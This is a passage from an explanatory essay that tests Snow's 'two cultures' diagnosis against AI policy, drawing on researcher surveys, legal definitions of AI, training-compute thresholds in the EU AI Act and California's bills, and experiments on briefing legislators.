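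The theory resembles Snow's, but Caplan's researchers were social scientists, the group Snow had hoped in 1963 would become a third culture between the other two. In Caplan's theory, they are on one side of the gap. The theory also attributes the gap much more to incentives than to ignorance. If it is right, an official could understand a study perfectly and still have no reason to use it, and teaching more science in schools would do little to help.

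Joshua Newman, Adrian Cherney and Brian Head (2016) tested the theory in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* They surveyed more than 2,000 policy officials in Australia, interviewed 126 public servants, and concluded that the picture of two communities was misleading. Some officials valued and used academic research much more than others did. A simple contrast between researchers and policymakers also hides a division inside government between politicians and the administrators who advise them.

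That is better evidence than anything Snow had, because it comes from a large number of officials answering the same questions. But people may overstate how much research they read when a researcher asks them, and the survey covered one country and academic research in general, so it can't show how well officials cope with a highly technical subject. Still, the survey makes it hard to treat policymakers as a single group with a single attitude to expertise, as the phrase "two cultures" implies.

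### Programmers, technologists and AI ethicists

By the 2010s, programmers had replaced physicists as the technical side of the comparison. President Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia used Snow's lecture in a 2014 speech about security and freedom online, soon after Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of American surveillance. Ilves complained that programmers who had never read the basic works of liberal democracy were inventing better ways to track people because they could. He also said that humanists didn't understand the technology and thought the collection of metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when) meant that the government was reading their email. As in Snow's lecture, each side is ignorant of something the other knows. But Snow emphasized what the humanists didn't know, while Ilves was at least as worried by what the technical people hadn't read.

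The security expert Bruce Schneier (2019) applied Snow's idea to technologists and policymakers, the pairing that now seems most familiar. In *We Must Bridge the Gap Between Technology and Policymaking*, an essay for the World Economic Forum, he wrote that the two groups live largely in separate worlds. He acknowledged that Snow had written about the sciences and the humanities, but treated this divide as another case of the same problem. Schneier wanted more "public-interest technologists", people with technical training who would work in government, charities and the press, much as public-interest lawyers do.

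Other writers have placed the divide within AI research. In *Atomist or Holist?*, Travis Greene, Amit Dhurandhar and Galit Shmueli (2022) argued that two ideologies lay behind the angry disputes that followed when AI conferences began asking authors to discuss the ethical effects of their work. Atomists think that facts can and should be kept apart from values, so a researcher can report a result and leave its use to others, while holists think the two can't be separated. Both groups work on AI rather than in public office. In September 2026, Lawrence and Spector wrote in *The American Scholar* about joining the liberal arts and technology, which brings the comparison back to education, where Snow started.

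| Source | One side | The other side | Does the other side govern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1959 | Scientists | Literary intellectuals | Only through the educated class they influence |
| Snow, 1960 | Scientific advisers | Ministers | Yes |
| Caplan | Social scientists | Government officials | Yes |
| Ilves | Programmers | Humanists | No |
| Schneier | Technologists | Policymakers | Yes |
| Greene and colleagues | Atomists in AI research | Holists in AI research | No |
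| Lawrence and Spector | Technology | The liberal arts | No |

### What the substitution changes

The Rede Lecture deals with policymakers only indirectly, as products of the traditional culture, while Schneier's argument is about policymakers themselves. Some of the best objections to Snow's argument therefore don't apply to Schneier's, which doesn't depend on whether book reviewers are typical of literature or influence the Treasury. He only has to show that policymakers don't understand the technology they make rules for, and that this leads to worse rules.

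Snow's argument was also about two bodies of knowledge, and the second is hard to identify when the phrase is applied to AI researchers and policymakers. Snow could ask a physicist about Dickens and a critic about entropy. Policymakers have no shared set of books, and The New Atlantis points out that a political leader today is more likely to be a lawyer than anything else, with an education that is neither scientific nor fully humanistic. Policymakers do know things that researchers often don't, such as which agency has the legal power to act or what a committee will vote for. But this is knowledge of how to get something done, and it doesn't include what Ilves wanted programmers to learn, which was why a free society might choose not to track its citizens. Someone who replaces humanists with policymakers in Snow's argument can easily lose sight of that question.

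The two sides also stand in a different relation. A novelist who knew no physics had no authority over physicists, but a legislator who knows nothing about AI can still regulate it, and may have to rely on an adviser to explain what the regulation will do. Snow described this kind of reliance in the Godkin Lectures. His example of Lindemann is a reason to doubt that placing a technologist beside the minister solves the problem, since Lindemann was a physicist with the prime minister's complete confidence and his figures were still wrong by a factor of ten. Schneier's proposal is safer because he wants many technologists, both inside and outside government, who can check one another's work.

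## Does the diagnosis fit AI policy?

Snow drew his evidence from parties and job interviews, but people who apply his idea to AI can use surveys, a large experiment and several laws. His claim that the members of each group share attitudes is the easiest to check, because AI researchers have answered many surveys.

### What AI researchers worry about

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked respondents what single thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or lost jobs (7%), and no single worry dominated.

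The 3% figure needs some care because the team counted worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, human disempowerment and general safety separately. Including them all brings the total to 12% at most, still a small minority, but that total leaves out any researcher who ranked extinction second. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, asked a smaller group whether existential threats were a relevant issue for AI research, and 42% agreed. The 2024 response rate was also under 8%, and respondents were judging much weaker systems than today's.

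The researchers did share an optimism that Snow would have recognised. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 official survey. Fewer than 1% thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. But researchers were divided on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. About half (51%) thought it was, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side.

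In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such splits. They used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a technology interview show, and sorted each premise as a fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value. On existential risk, they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. Beliefs about causes made up 40% of the underlying disagreements, forecasts 26%, present facts 19% and values 11%. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but that sample was too small to be sure.

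One of their pairs is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientists who both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system, and that there would be no second chance after a failure. Podcast guests often have a public position to defend, so they may disagree more than researchers in general. Still, these two have similar training and apparently similar values, yet they would give a government opposite advice.

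California legislators who wanted to follow scientists' advice on Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 had to choose which scientists to follow, much as Churchill had to choose between Tizard and Lindemann. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter supporting it, together with the law professor Lawrence Lessig. A group of University of California academics signed a letter opposing it, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued against it in the press. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

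### What each side doesn't know

Krafft and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of how researchers and policymakers define AI, though it is now seven years old. They surveyed two groups of researchers (98 and 86 people) and analysed 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. About two-thirds of the second group preferred definitions based on correct reasoning or on achieving set goals. In the policy documents, 57% of definitions were based on comparisons with human thought or behaviour, and 15 of the documents contained recommendations about AI but no definition of it.

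Such differences can affect how a law works. In the first group, 80% of researchers counted automatic licence plate readers as AI, but earlier research had found that city government employees didn't. An official who shares the employees' view may not realise that a law on AI covers the cameras. But the 40 documents are only loose evidence of what policymakers think, because companies and charities, including Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote some of them. Krafft and colleagues also worried that comparing AI with people would draw attention away from existing machines and towards hypothetical ones. That worry has dated, because people now use systems every day that hold conversations and write software.

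Legal definitions have since moved closer to what the researchers preferred. Krafft and colleagues recommended a 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Congress put almost the same words into federal law in January 2021, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a later version. Some public bodies still use the older wording. The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026) lists a task force in Guam that defines AI partly as the simulation of human intelligence. The North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) cited the federal definition in a briefing for legislators, but also described a "self-aware" type of AI, which it said does not exist yet.

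Recent surveys of officials mostly ask for opinions and don't test knowledge. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and found a mixture of concern, optimism and uncertainty, with a majority in favour of government oversight. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll in March used AI in their work, but that there was confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so. This confusion is weak evidence of ignorance, since Hinton and Li also disagreed about how to regulate AI.

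There is even less evidence about what researchers don't know about government. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020), the legal scholar Erdélyi and the computer scientist Goldsmith argued from experience that many people involved in AI policy mistake regulation for a set of orders from the state. In practice, regulators often lack the expertise to work alone and develop rules with companies, academics and others. A researcher who keeps away out of distaste therefore loses a chance to influence the rules. Erdélyi and Goldsmith were equally critical of decisions made without consulting technical experts, which they said had led to unworkable policies. Their account is plausible and, like Snow's, criticizes both sides, but they had no survey to support it.

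### Who has the expertise

Few members of Congress come from technical work. IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation, listed 11 engineers, a physicist, a chemist, a software engineer and a computer systems analyst in an earlier Congress, together about 3% of the 535 voting members. The list is based on occupation, so it leaves out members who studied science but worked in other fields. It also leaves out staff and advisers, and the historian David Edgerton made a similar objection to Snow's picture of Britain.

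Congress has less expert help than it used to. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees had roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, while the UK Parliament still has a similar office, set up in 1989. Noveck added that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision had moved responsibility for complex regulation from specialists in federal agencies to already overstretched congressional offices.

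The executive branches in Britain and the United States have hired AI specialists, mainly to test advanced models. Each country announced an AI Safety Institute in 2023, since renamed the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Such specialists are still scarce in government. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, of whom 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at the companies building the most advanced models. These figures describe one panel rather than the whole profession, and they don't measure whether ministers take the specialists' advice. Even seniority doesn't guarantee that, since Tizard held the senior post in 1940 and still lost to Lindemann.

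At least some legislators want to hear from academics. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 replies, about 2%. The survey asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each on AI. Academics and think tanks came second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans, which doesn't fit the contempt for science that Snow described. But legislators with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply. Members of Congress also ask for help in private. *Problem Solving and the Demand for Expert Information in Congress* examined the reports they requested from their research service between 1997 and 2017, and found strong evidence that public attention to a problem increases demand for expert information.

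A greater worry is who supplies the expertise. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), which covers how governments consult citizens, policymakers struggle to understand AI, and the experts they turn to often work for its major suppliers or have ties to them. If that is right, a government can have plenty of scientific advice and still get a one-sided view. Snow wanted to bring scientists into government but said much less about who would pay them.

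### A threshold worked through

Some rules in AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, for which the threshold is 10²⁶. These thresholds are a good place to look for harm from ignorance because applying them requires arithmetic.

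A language model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. In a dense model, where every token uses every parameter, the total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. With 10¹² parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10¹³ tokens, that is

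6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which puts the model just over California's line and well over the EU's. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which changes the answer a great deal.

| Model with 10¹² parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above EU line? | Above California line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
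| Dense, half the data | 10¹² | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Sparse | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

All three could be advertised as trillion-parameter models. A legislator who didn't know the difference might set the limit by parameter count, which would cover the sparse model along with a dense one that took twenty times as much computation. That mistake could do real harm, but a competent adviser could correct it in an afternoon.

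The adviser couldn't settle where to set the threshold. Raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ spares some companies the cost of complying and leaves the public with whatever risk their models carry. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the cost, and arithmetic doesn't help with that. An engineer can estimate how dangerous a model of a given size is likely to be, but LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about this kind of forecast.

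California's two bills test the diagnosis fairly well. SB 1047 also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, together with a training cost of more than $100 million. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ figure, a year later. The bills differ mainly in what they require of developers. SB 53 relies mostly on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, and drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Newsom's acceptance of the same number in a milder law suggests that the burden on developers mattered more than the technical argument about the threshold. That argument still played some part, since he objected in 2024 that size was a poor guide to danger.

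Politicians also disagree about who should set such rules. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted two failed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws before the White House proposed a federal framework in March 2026. A senator couldn't use technical training to decide whether California or the federal government should make the rules.

### Money, secrecy and access

Snow blamed ignorance for harm to public decisions, but there are other possible explanations, including commercial interest. Jacobson and colleagues found evidence of this in Idaho, which in 2019 became the first state to regulate the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The legislature unanimously passed a bill requiring public access to the data behind these tools. The head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, played a central part in drafting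 it. A requirement to show that the tools were free of bias was dropped before the bill passed. The coalition's head seems to have understood the technology well, and he had a commercial reason to oppose it because his industry loses business when judges release more people without bail.

Colorado's experience fits Snow's view better. In 2021 its legislature regulated insurers' use of AI to set prices, after hearing from ten insurance associations, twelve campaign groups and no academics. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. The academics may have made the difference, but the second bill also faced much weaker lobbying and dealt with schools and police rather than private insurers.

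Secrecy and unequal access explain the 2026 dispute over who may see new models before release better than Snow's diagnosis does. In June, President Trump's administration announced a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration wouldn't release details of the framework.

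Even if every member of Congress had a doctorate in machine learning, they couldn't judge from the public record whether the government was right to step in. They would need to see its tests and its reasons. The case is closer to what Snow called "cardinal choices," which a few people make in secret, than to the ignorance of science he met at dinner parties. Outsiders also can't tell how well officials understood the models, because secrecy would hide a bad decision as well as a good one.

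### Teaching legislators

Education can't fully solve the problem if ignorance is only part of it. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on how to reach legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some messages gave expert information and a fact sheet, and others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

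*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control message and stories raised it by 34%, and concludes that the two worked equally well. Messages about ethics also did as well as messages about economic competition. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, though those with fewer probably need the help more.

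This is a large, well-designed trial, but it measured attention, and a click doesn't show that anyone understood the fact sheet, let alone wrote a better law. The result should also worry anyone who hopes accurate information will prevail by itself. Barraclough thought Lindemann's real talent was for making a complicated proposal easy to sell, and an AI company or campaign group could do the same with a good story.

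Personal briefings may go further. The political scientist Adam Zelizer, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on four bills each, chosen at random from 16. He found that legislators take cues from informed colleagues. His study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that a legislature doesn't need to train every member. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) notes that legislators with scientific or technical degrees often become trusted sources for their colleagues. The 3% figure may therefore be less discouraging than it sounds, provided that the other 97% know which colleagues to ask.

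Existing courses mostly teach people to use AI, not to regulate it. Kansas representative Sean Willcott briefs colleagues on chatbots and worries about how well people understand the tools' limits, according to Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). Wilson (2026), of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, asked Congress for $1 million to create a House office that would train members and staff to adopt new technology. Other schemes send technologists into government, as Schneier recommends. Wagstaff, who advised Congress after nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, spoke about the experience in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Nobody seems to have tested such placements the way Schiff and Schiff tested emails, so the evidence of their effect on legislation is mostly anecdotal.

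Republicans and Democrats disagree even about the remedy of adding AI expertise to government. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support it.

### Humanists at AI companies

Some AI companies have tried to narrow the gap from the other side by hiring humanists. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, leads work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models. She was the main author of a long document, published in January 2026, describing the values the company wants Claude to have. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, studies the ethics of AI assistants and how to choose principles for AI when people disagree about values. They work on the sort of question that Arnold and Leavis thought science couldn't answer, and their answers can affect how a product responds to millions of people.

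That is closer contact between Snow's original two cultures than he found in Cambridge, and it partly answers President Ilves's complaint about programmers who hadn't read the basic works of liberal democracy. It does much less to close the gap between researchers and policymakers. A philosopher at an AI company advises the company, which can ignore the advice and keep it private. Legislators benefit when companies publish this work, as Anthropic did with its document, but they still can't see most of what went into it or question those responsible unless they agree to testify.
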